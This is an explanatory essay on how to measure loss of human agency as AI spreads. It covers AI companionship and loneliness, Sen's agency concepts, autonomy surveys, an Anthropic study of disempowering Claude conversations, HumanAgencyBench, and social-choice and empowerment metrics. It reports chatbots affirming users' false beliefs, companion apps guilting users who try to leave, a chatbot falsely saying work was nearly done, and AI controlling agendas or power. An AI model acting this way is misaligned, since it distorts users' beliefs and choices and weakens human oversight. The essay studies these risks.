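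Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who felt emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use then tended to feel more isolated (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of how connected people felt, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots, but using chatbots did not predict feeling less connected. So even among measures of feeling, the choice of measure can affect whether AI company appears harmful.

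### People with no one else

There is a good case that AI company helps people who have nobody to talk to. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or writing a journal. The companion helped mainly because people felt heard. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. In another study that De Freitas cites, 3 per cent of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves.

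A widow whose friends are dead loses no human company by talking to a chatbot when she lies awake at three in the morning. Her relief is real even if it wears off by lunchtime, and it should count for something even though her social network is unchanged. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot does not give people the sense of being known by another person. That may be true, but this widow has no one else to talk to at that hour.

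People with few friends may also be the most exposed to harm from AI companions. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that companions can be very useful to isolated people, but that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact, particularly among users who already lack support. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. These people may already have been unhappy, but companies that earn more when users stay longer have little reason to encourage them to see other people. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, which found that all five used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave, such as making them feel guilty.

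### Supplement or replacement

Suppose two widows each start talking to an AI companion for an hour a day, and both become much less lonely. One saw nobody before and still sees nobody. The other used to have lunch with her sister twice a week and no longer bothers. Their loneliness scores are identical. A researcher needs to know how many hours each woman spent with other people, before and after she got the companion, to tell that AI has added to the first woman's company and replaced some of the second's.

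A fall in those hours is not always a loss, since the sister may have bullied the widow. It would help to ask why the lunches stopped and whether the sister would still come if the widow fell ill. Researchers also need a comparison group, because old people tend to lose company whether or not they use AI.

The wording of survey questions matters more now that people can talk to chatbots. Someone who talks to one every night might truthfully say that she has "someone to talk to" and seldom lacks companionship. If more people answered this way, measured support could rise even as fewer people would drive each other to hospital. Questions about support should therefore say "a person", and surveys could ask about AI separately.

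Even a trial with all these measures could miss part of the effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that people who redirect their attention to AI also take company away from their family and friends. When the widow stops going to lunch, her sister eats alone too. A trial that randomly assigns individuals does not count the sister's loss, because she is not in the trial. If half a town spent its evenings with AI companions, a resident who had never used one would find fewer people to meet. National time diaries would record that resident's extra hours alone, because they sample people whether or not they use AI.

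## Personal agency, felt and actual

The old man ran the village hall because he wanted the village to have somewhere to meet, not for his own sake. He still wanted this on evenings when the committee left him tired and cross. Sen separates goals like this from well-being, which is how a person's own life is going, including their health, skills and company. Agency is what someone can do in pursuit of whatever they value, such as a village hall, a rainforest or the care of other people's children. Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, gives the example of someone who advances their agency goals by volunteering late into the evening at a homeless shelter, but whose well-being suffers because they become exhausted and anxious. When the old man left the committee, he lost some of his agency, and neither a test of his grip nor a count of his friends would show that loss.

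Sen does not count every goal. The person must have reason to value it, which excludes cruelty and theft. (Alkire points out that his concept is therefore little use for studying how people exercise power over others for bad ends.)

### Control, effective power and authenticity

Suppose the old man wants the hall to open on Sundays. If he chairs the committee and sets the hours, he has what Sen calls control. If he has left the committee, but its new members open the hall on Sundays because villagers like him want them to, he has effective power without control. Things happen, in Sen's words, "in line with what we would have chosen and because of it". If the hall opens on Sundays only because its owner has let it to a café, he gets what he wants but has no power over it. The last two cases differ in what would have happened if the villagers had wanted the hall shut. Alkire (2015), in *The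 Capability Approach and Well-Being Measurement for Public Policy*, cites a similar case, from an official French commission that Sen helped to lead, in which people do well only because a benevolent dictator has chosen well for them.

Effective agency is how much the choices of a person or group actually change what happens, in line with their values. It includes both control and effective power. Perceived agency is how much control a person believes they have over their life and surroundings, which may be more or less than they actually have. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described an experiment in which office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Although every ticket had the same chance of winning, those who had picked their own later asked an average of $8.67 to sell it, while those assigned a ticket asked $1.96.

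People can also feel less powerful when their actual agency has grown. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in the United States, wrote that after he learnt to read, the thought of freedom was always there to "torment me with a sense of my wretched condition". Reading had made him more able to act, but a survey of how powerful he felt might have recorded a loss.

Authenticity, or acting on values that are one's own, is separate from agency. A cult member, for example, may recruit very effectively in service of values that are not his own. Sharma and colleagues hold that agency without authenticity is not empowerment. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a building project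 that would clear a forest. An AI system might persuade her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or she might understand the facts and her own values but let the system write a public comment that does not express those values.

This definition deliberately leaves a lot out. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values counts as empowered within it, although he can change very little. Someone can also defer to an expert without being disempowered, as long as the advice does not distort what that person believes, values or does. So a study that uses the definition can detect some ways of losing effective agency, but not when the range of things people can influence shrinks.

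### Questions about decisions and power

Researchers who study poverty and the position of women have spent decades trying to measure agency in surveys. Some use stand-ins such as schooling or land ownership. Alkire objects that two people can own the same fields and tools but differ greatly in their power to live as they want. One may love farming, while the other longs to play the guitar in the city but stays for his ageing parents. Survey questions that ask about agency more directly differ in how much they rely on feeling.

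| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Who usually decides about major household purchases? | what happens in the household |
| If you wished to make that decision, could you? | a guess about something that has not happened |
| On which step of a ladder of power do you stand? | a feeling, and a comparison with other people |
| Do you do this because others make you, or because you value it? | how people understand their own motives |
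| How sure are you that you can lift 50 pounds? | a belief that a test could check |

The first question comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which ask it about six matters, including a woman's own health care, the money she earns and visits to her family. Of the questions, it asks for the closest thing to a plain fact. But when a woman answers that her husband buys the food, the reason may be that he has forbidden her to do it or that she hates shopping. Ruth Alsop and Nina Heinsohn recommended adding the second question to tell these cases apart. This helps, though a woman who has never tried to overrule her husband may not know the answer.

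For the ladder of power, the interviewer describes ten steps, with people who are completely powerless and without rights at the bottom and people with a lot of power and rights at the top. Respondents say where they stand today and where they stood ten years ago. Alkire objects that nobody knows whether a respondent was thinking of her husband, her boss or the government. A woman may run her household, have recently gained a real vote, and be unable to take a job because custom forbids it, yet she has to give one number for all of this. The ladder also encourages people to compare themselves with others. If everybody in a country lost influence at the same rate, each person might reasonably keep choosing the same step.

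Because no single question is enough, Solava Ibrahim and Alkire proposed a short set of indicators in 2007 that surveys in any country could use. The indicators cover how much control people feel they have over everyday personal decisions, who makes decisions in the household, how autonomous people are in particular areas of life, and whether they think they can change things in their own lives and communities. Only the household questions are mainly factual. The questions about change are at least about results, but they cover what people expect rather than what happened the last time they tried.

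The question about lifting comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who used it as practice before harder ones. The answer can be checked by having the person try to lift a 50-pound weight. Bandura also studied proxy agency, where people get someone with more skill or influence to act for them, partly to avoid the work of learning to do it themselves. Asking a chatbot to write to the landlord is similar. Proxy agency can be real, but the person's feeling of control depends on her own judgement of whether the proxy is doing what she wants.

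### The Relative Autonomy Index

The Relative Autonomy Index, which grew out of work by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, is the most developed measure of whether people act on their own values. Respondents consider something they do, such as housework or sending a child to school, and rate possible reasons for doing it on a scale of 1 to 4. External reasons are rewards, punishments and other people's orders. Introjected reasons involve guilt, shame or what others will think. Autonomous reasons are the person's own beliefs that the activity is valuable or right, whether or not others agree.

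EMERGE, a catalogue of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, gives the scoring. If e, i and a are a person's average ratings for external, introjected and autonomous reasons, then

index = 3a − 2e − i

The result runs from −9, for someone who acts entirely under pressure, to +9. Take an invented woman who does all the housework. Early in her marriage she does it mostly because her husband and his mother insist, so she rates external reasons at 3.5, introjected ones at 3 and autonomous ones at 1.5:

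3 × 1.5 − 2 × 3.5 − 3 = −5.5

Twenty years later she rates them at 1.5, 2 and 3.5:

3 × 3.5 − 2 × 1.5 − 2 = +5.5

Unlike satisfaction scores, the weighted score is unaffected by a general drift in how people use the scale, as long as the drift affects all the reasons equally. The weights add up to zero, so a person who starts rating every reason half a point higher gets the same score as before.

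*Measuring Autonomy*, a study of rural Bangladesh, concluded that the index was broadly valid and reliable. *Measuring Women's Autonomy in Chad and its Associations with Breastfeeding Practices* (Vaz, Pratley and Alkire, 2015) used a national survey and found that women acted less autonomously than men in all eight areas of life it covered. This is evidence against the suspicion that people with little power always describe their lives as freely chosen. Researchers are still adapting the questions to new groups, and *Developing an Instrument to Measure Autonomy* (Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta, 2026) does so for middle-class women in Delhi. *Motivational autonomy and internalized norms*, a survey tool from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), replaces the list of reasons with short descriptions of people who act from different motives.

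### Whether feelings of control adapt

The hypothetical woman's score rose by 11 points while she went on doing the same housework. She may have come to take pride in it, or she may have stopped noticing the pressure because she no longer resisted. She might still be unable to refuse the work. The index would rise by 5.5 in each case.

*Measuring Agency* describes how Alkire's team tried out autonomy questions in Kerala on a deliberately chosen sample of 220 people. Most of the women deeply valued their household duties as part of being a good and responsible woman. The researchers and interviewers wondered how far those values had adapted to a culture in which women had little chance of avoiding housework, though the women could fairly have asked the same about the interviewers' values. Alkire proposes measuring both autonomy and ability. Autonomy is whether people act on what they themselves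 value. Ability is whether they can do things that people generally have reason to value, such as travelling to the next town alone or getting legal help for a divorce, whether or not they want to. Two women may both score +5.5 for autonomy, but they are in very different positions if only one of them could leave the housework undone.

Researchers have studied adaptation in feelings of control much less than adaptation in satisfaction. The Parkinson's patients whose life satisfaction held steady felt less able to pursue their goals after a year. A year is too short to show whether their sense of ability would have recovered later, as satisfaction often does. Some recovery is plausible because people drop goals they keep failing to reach. For example, a man who no longer hopes to influence the council may feel in control of everything he still tries to do.

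### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They did not ask users how they felt. A transcript seldom shows what the user truly values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient believes about the illness. Whether this control harms the patient depends on how the doctor behaves.

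One Claude model discarded conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and conversations in which the user had malicious aims. A more capable Claude model then rated the rest for three kinds of potential, each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | the chatbot confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 0.076% |
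| Value judgments | the user relies on the chatbot for moral judgments in general | between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Actions | the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | between 0.01% and 0.076% |

The first figure amounts to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 like them. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture. The rate was less than 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

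In most of the cases about beliefs, users themselves brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, the chatbot agreed emphatically, and they built on its agreement. In the cases about value judgments, people asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and the chatbot gave a verdict without asking what mattered to them. In the cases about actions, it often wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, sometimes with instructions about how many hours to wait before sending them. Users rarely pushed back.

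The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. In 0.018 per cent, or about 270, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Typically, these users had sent a message the chatbot drafted, regretted it, and said things like "It wasn't me." The researchers found no clear case of a distorted value judgment. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

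The ratings are rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and the 8 per cent figure depends on telling mild cases from moderate ones. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. A Claude model judged what Claude had said, so it may have missed errors it would have made itself. The study covers one company's product, and users of other chatbots may differ.

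The study's most important limit for detecting slow decline is that it assessed each conversation separately. A man could ask a chatbot every evening for ten years whether he should see his friends without any single transcript being rated as severe.

### What users approved of

Sharma and colleagues studied how people felt about such conversations using a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This held for distortion of beliefs, value judgments and actions.

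Approval was above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values. The method for identifying these cases makes both results likely. The signs of a false belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", while the signs of a distorted action included expressions of regret, and people who regret what a chatbot made them do will not usually give it a thumbs up. The results may also partly reflect that people notice when a chatbot has led them to act badly but not when it has misled them, since a person who knew that a belief was false would not hold it.

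The finding about potential avoids this problem, because the researchers did not use gratitude or regret to identify potential. It has other weaknesses, though. Few people rate a chatbot, and those who do may be unusual. They rate a whole conversation, so the thumbs up may be for something else in it. And nobody knows how the same users would have rated a chatbot that had challenged them. Still, the finding shows that a company that watched its ratings for signs of harm to users' agency would have seen nothing wrong.

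In the same data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential grew over the year and rose sharply around June 2025. A shift towards personal subjects explains only part of the growth, since the rate also rose within those subjects. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know what explains the rest. Newer models may have contributed, people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings.

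Approval matters beyond any one conversation because companies use people's preferences to train their models. They often do this through a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would like best. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 prompts written to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgment. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering. This result is less worrying than the raw ratings would suggest, but it also means that training of this kind would not remove the problem.

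### People who feel more capable

A chatbot can also make people feel, often with good reason, that they have more power over their own lives. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used a chatbot every day. Between April and July 2025, they collected video diaries, interviewed people for about two hours at home or at work, and interviewed twelve of them again later. Google funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

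The most common experience people described was a stronger sense of agency. They felt better able to get tasks done, think clearly, manage their emotions and deal with other people. Charmaine in Singapore (all names are pseudonyms) credited her chatbot with better emails, more respect from male colleagues and higher pay. Koh, whose son is autistic, had not known what to ask the specialists. He could now judge whether they knew their subject, and said he no longer felt out of control. If these accounts are right, people's effective agency increased along with their sense of agency.

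The feeling also persisted after failures that might have been expected to weaken it. Rhonda, who runs a small business in the United States, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to do it herself. She kept using the chatbot, which she said had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult, and had taken her from about 60 per cent of her potential to over 80. Beacock and colleagues argue that people like Rhonda judge a chatbot less by its reliability than by how using it makes them feel about themselves. That is a sensible way to decide whether a tool is worth its faults, provided the feeling is accurate.

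The interviews could not establish how accurate this sense of agency was. Beacock and colleagues say that some of the gains may be illusory, or may weaken abilities people will need later. They noticed that the people with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. Angela had several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. She called her chatbot a big sister and said it had helped her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Isaac, a young man in Singapore who had always felt in charge of his life, noticed no change. People in Angela's position have the most to gain from good advice, but they also have the fewest friends to tell them when the advice is bad.

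The choice of participants biases the results upwards, because people who find that a chatbot makes them less capable will often stop using it every day. Yet even these enthusiasts seldom felt that AI gave them more influence over the labour market, the government or technology itself. Elsa, an actor and writer in Germany, felt powerless over what AI would do to society: "I can't stop it." Several participants also worried about losing their own skills. Separate survey questions about control over private life and public affairs might show the two diverging, while a single question about control would combine them.

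### Testing assistants instead of people

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) instead tested the AI systems. Their benchmark, *HumanAgencyBench*, contains 3,000 invented user requests, 500 for each of six behaviours that they think support human agency. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the requests, 25 language models answered them, and OpenAI's o3 scored the answers by deducting points for listed faults. GPT-4.1 and o3 were among the 25, so o3 also scored its own answers.

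| Behaviour | What the invented user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | leaves out something essential | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | asks the assistant to make a major life decision, and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
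| Encouraging learning | asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | asks the assistant to be a partner, for example, or a financial adviser | 33.0% |

The developers' models had very different strengths. Anthropic's did best at handing important decisions back to the user (59.5 per cent) and xAI's did worst (17.8 per cent), but Anthropic's were also the most inclined to talk people out of unusual values. Newer models did not reliably do better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 90 per cent for maintaining social boundaries, while its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 12.7 per cent. The newest models tested date from summer 2025, so the figures are more useful as evidence that these behaviours can change quickly than as a guide to today's assistants.

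The benchmark reflects opinions about what agency requires, and people disagree about some of them. When 468 people scored 900 of the answers, an individual's scores agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The judging model agreed better with the human average, at 0.58. An experienced user may prefer an assistant that guesses to one that asks clarifying questions, and a lonely person may want the companionship that the scoring penalises. Sturgeon and colleagues say that developers should not try to maximise the scores.

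The benchmark does not measure any person's agency. An assistant might politely hand a decision back to a user, who might then reply "just tell me" and do whatever it said next. Each test also consists of a single request, whereas people come to depend on an assistant over months. The benchmark is still useful as an early warning because a company can run it before release, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. A randomised trial could then test whether people who use a high-scoring assistant end up with more say over their lives than people who use a low-scoring one.

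### When felt agency rises and effective agency falls

The feeling of being in control comes mostly from things people do often. Suppose a woman uses an assistant for 300 small jobs a year, such as booking appointments and answering letters, and it does them well. Once in ten years she has a serious dispute, perhaps over a disability benefit. An official used to hear her out and would sometimes change the decision, but an automated system now decides these disputes and never changes a decision. If someone asks how much control she has over her everyday life, she will think of the 300 jobs and answer, truthfully, that she has more than ever. She will not discover that she has lost the chance to get a decision changed until her next dispute, and then she may think she failed because her case was weak.

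Competition can have a similar effect. If 100 people apply for four jobs, their average chance is 4 per cent. If they all get an assistant that writes an excellent application in ten minutes, each will feel more capable, but the average chance will still be 4 per cent. If employers then stop trusting applications and give two of the jobs to people they already know, the average for the 100 falls to 2 per cent. Each applicant's letter is better than the one she would have written herself, so she cannot tell from her own experience that her position has got worse.

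People can also lose the means of noticing that they have lost agency. Someone who follows an AI assistant's recommendation and is pleased with the result rarely learns what would have happened if she had refused, and if she asks the assistant whether its advice worked, she is relying on the same source twice. If her values shift towards whatever it recommends, she will describe her choices as her own and score well on the Relative Autonomy Index. Some of these shifts are welcome, and a woman whose chatbot introduces her to opera has lost nothing. It would be more worrying if she could no longer get a different result when she wanted one.

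Researchers could test directly whether people's goals affect what happens to them, which people's feelings of control cannot show. Before people consult an assistant or appeal to an office, researchers could ask them to write down what they want to happen and why, then record what happens. Over many cases, they could check whether people who wanted different things got different results, and whether people still endorsed those results a year later. This method would take a lot of work and would miss goals that people had already given up, but it would distinguish people who win a dispute from those who only find it easier to write a letter about it.

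## Human influence over institutions

Survey respondents usually know how much say they have at home and at work, but they cannot easily tell how much say people in general have over a government or an economy. A loss of influence that everyone shares may not change their answers. To detect such a loss, researchers have to study the institution: who can make the final decision, who chooses the options, and whether the result would differ if people wanted something else.

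### AI adoption and labour's share of income

The simplest indicators are economic statistics, such as the share of workers or firms that use AI and labour's share of income, which is the part of a country's income that goes to workers as pay rather than to owners of capital. A large and lasting fall in labour's share would fit the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because firms and governments would have less reason to listen to people whose work they need less.

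Suppose an economy's yearly output grows from 100 to 300 while labour's share falls from 60 to 30 per cent. Total pay rises from 60 to 90, so workers can buy 50 per cent more and may well report being more satisfied. But firms now have more reason to serve whoever receives the other 210.

When labour's share of income falls, the people who receive the income that labour loses may be the same workers, if they own shares through their pension funds. They would then have lost the power to strike but could still spend. A fall in labour's share is therefore better evidence that influence is shifting than that people as a whole are losing it. People can also lose influence while the share holds steady, for instance if officials keep their salaries but merely approve what an AI system recommends.

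Adoption figures are even harder to interpret. An undated forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that they do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. Two benefits offices where every caseworker uses AI daily would both report 100 per cent adoption, even if AI fills in forms in one, leaving caseworkers more time to hear appeals, and decides the appeals in the other. The post suggests interviewing the people who use AI in each setting, which would quickly reveal the difference. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes, the first of Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities is to distinguish AI that adds to human abilities from AI that displaces human influence.

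### Decisive coalitions

A more direct approach is to work out who can settle a decision. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) does this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

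Suppose the village hall committee has five members and decides by majority. Any three members can settle a question, so the committee has ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each way to pick three members from five. The table shows what happens if AI systems take over the seats one at a time.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
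| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the humans still hold a majority, but they can decide something without AI support only if all three agree. With three AI members, the humans can no longer decide anything on their own, and the AI members can decide everything. Each added AI member lowers the human share of the seats by the same 20 percentage points, but the number of all-human coalitions falls by six, then three, then one. The humans therefore lose most of their ability to act without AI support when AI takes the first seat, which is when their share of the seats would cause the least alarm.

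Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three pathways by which AI can reduce human agency. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the deciding group, as in the table. In human disenfranchisement, people leave the group. If the committee shrank from five humans to one, the number of minimal coalitions would fall from ten to one, and their size from three to one. A researcher who tracked only composition would miss this change, because every decisive coalition would still be all human. In agenda control, AI shapes which options reach the people who decide.

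The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) describes this structure, well known in social choice theory, in which the only winning coalitions are one core group and every larger group that contains it. If the core group has one member, that member is a dictator. But the definition also covers a jury of twelve that must be unanimous, because its only decisive coalition is all twelve jurors, and nobody would call that jury disempowered. The end state is alarming when the core group is small or consists of AI systems, so the number of minimal coalitions has to be interpreted together with their size and membership.

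In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), a RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state, in which AI systems are in control. The systems would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complicated. The last two could apply well before the end state, so Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to.

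They also suggest requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions where the stakes are high. How much influence such a rule gives humans depends on its details. A committee with two humans and three AI members could guarantee a human in every decisive coalition by requiring four votes instead of three. The two humans could then block anything together, but they could not pass anything without AI support. One human who always agreed with the AI members would be enough to satisfy the rule.

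### Agenda control

Counting votes can mislead even when every voter is human. Suppose someone leaves money to the village hall, and five human members must choose between a new roof, a new kitchen and a car park. Two members rank them roof, kitchen, car park; two rank them kitchen, car park, roof; and the fifth ranks them car park, roof, kitchen. An AI assistant arranges a vote between two of the options, then a second vote between the winner and the remaining option, and each member votes for the option they prefer.

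| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof or kitchen | Roof (3–2) | Roof or car park | Car park (3–2) |
| Kitchen or car park | Kitchen (4–1) | Kitchen or roof | Roof (3–2) |
| Car park or roof | Car park (3–2) | Car park or kitchen | Kitchen (4–1) |

The assistant has no vote and hides nothing, but it can produce any of the three results by choosing the order. All ten minimal coalitions still consist entirely of humans. Preferences do not always form a circle like this, but an assistant that draws up the shortlist can use a simpler method and leave an option out. Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three pathways because people would not know about the options that AI had excluded.

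An auditor could look for this by asking members to write down the options they want to consider before they see the AI's list. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas before he consults a model, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. If members' own suggestions repeatedly failed to reach a vote, the committee would have lost influence, whatever its voting rules. But the AI would only have given good advice if members debated their own ideas and then preferred one of the AI's.

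### Rubber-stamping

People can also keep a formal veto but stop using it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which people keep formal authority after losing effective influence. RAND's interview suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is the easiest to record, but it has two very different explanations.

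Suppose an AI system assesses 1,000 benefit claims a month, and officials override ten of its assessments. Perhaps the system made ten mistakes and the officials caught them all. Or perhaps it made 100 and they caught one in ten. If officials never overrule a correct assessment, then

override rate = error rate × catch rate

and both cases give 1 per cent. A falling override rate could therefore mean that the AI is improving or that the officials have stopped reading.

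The forum post on measuring disempowerment proposes testing reviewers by sending them cases that they ought to flag. If an auditor slipped 50 wrong assessments into the officials' work, the careful officials would catch nearly all of them and the careless ones about five. (Airports test screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.) The auditor could then divide the override rate by the catch rate to estimate the AI's error rate. With five caught out of 50, the true catch rate could plausibly lie between 3 and 22 per cent. That is enough to establish rubber-stamping, but it narrows the AI's error rate only to somewhere between 5 and 30 per cent.

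The auditor should mix correct assessments with the planted errors, or an official who rejected everything would get full marks. The auditor must also withdraw the planted errors before anyone loses a benefit because of them. If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the catch rate will overstate how many real errors officials catch. One commenter on the post thinks the method would probably catch many failures of oversight, but mainly those that its designers expected. The commenter adds that institutions also fail for reasons other than inattention. Officials may see a mistake and keep quiet for fear of liability, or report it and wait months for an answer. So the auditor should also follow real cases that officials flag, and record how many decisions change and how soon.

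### Empowerment in bits

Coalitions and vetoes exist where there are rules about who decides. Researchers in robotics and artificial life have a more general measure of influence, which they call empowerment. It is the amount of influence an agent's actions could have on what the agent later perceives. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with a corkscrew: most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open. More exactly, if A is what the person does and S is what then happens,

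empowerment = the largest possible value of H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what will happen, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did. The difference is how much the action determines what happens. "Largest possible" means that the calculation uses whichever way of choosing actions makes this difference greatest, even if nobody would behave that way.

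When each action has one certain result, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, and the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Four outcomes give 2 bits and eight give 3. If every action leads to the same result, there is only one outcome and the answer is 0.

Having more actions does not by itself increase empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of 100 actions that all have the same effect, which provide no empowerment. A claimant who can word her appeal in a hundred ways has no empowerment over the decision if the appeal is always refused. If one of the 100 actions had a different effect, empowerment would be 1 bit, since she could choose between two outcomes. That 1 bit is the largest value possible across all ways of choosing actions. If she picked actions at random, she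 would almost never choose the one with the different effect, and the difference between the two uncertainties would be only about 0.08 bits.

Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the outcomes. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, imagine a person with four possible goals and an AI system that can set up her surroundings in two ways. In the first, she has a board of seven switches that affect none of her goals. At each of three steps she can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. In the second, the switches do nothing, but she can attain any of the four goals, which gives only 13 distinguishable histories, or 3.7 bits. An AI system built to maximise her empowerment would give her the useless switches.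 An app with hundreds of display settings but no way to appeal against its decisions would be a similar real-world example.

### The 2026 human-power metric

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count attainable goals instead of outcomes, and say that Sen's capability approach inspired them. For each goal a person might have, they estimate C, the probability that she would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. The estimate relies on a model of how people behave, which can allow for mistakes, limited knowledge and false expectations. Her power in bits is then

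power = log₂ (sum of C² over all the goals)

The measure squares C so that reliable control counts for more than luck. Its axioms require only an exponent above 1, and 2 is used partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain scores log₂ k, and someone who attains each with probability 1/k scores −log₂ k.

The forum post on disempowerment illustrates the difference between the two measures with an example. If an AI gave you a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons, you would not be very powerful. Suppose a simpler remote has four buttons, which turn on the light, the heating, the radio or the fan. A woman may want any one of these and can press one button.

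| Remote control | Empowerment | Human power |
|---|---|---|
| All four buttons labelled | 2 | 2 |
| Two labelled, two blank | 2 | 1.3 |
| No labels | 2 | −2 |
| Every button turns on the light | 0 | 0 |

Without labels, she has a one in four chance of getting whatever she wants, so her power is log₂ (4 × ¼²) = −2. Her empowerment is still 2 bits, because the buttons have four different effects whether or not she knows which is which. If two of the buttons are labelled, she can be sure of two goals and has a one in two chance of each of the others, so her power is log₂ (1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼), or about 1.3.

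The human-power metric gives the more sensible answer about labels. It is less convincing that the remote with no labels scores below the one that can only turn on the light. Heitzig and Potham's reasoning is that chance controls the result in the first case, while nothing does in the second. But most people would rather have the unlabelled remote, since after a few presses they would know what it did. The negative score applies to someone who gets only one press. (In the main version of the metric, at least one possible goal is always already met, so scores cannot fall below zero.)

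Empowerment can account for some kinds of ignorance. If someone rewired the remote at random before every press, empowerment would be 0 bits when calculated for a person who did not know the current wiring. Salge and colleagues distinguish this calculation from the one for a person who knows the state of the world. But when the wiring is fixed and only the labels are missing, empowerment stays at 2 bits.

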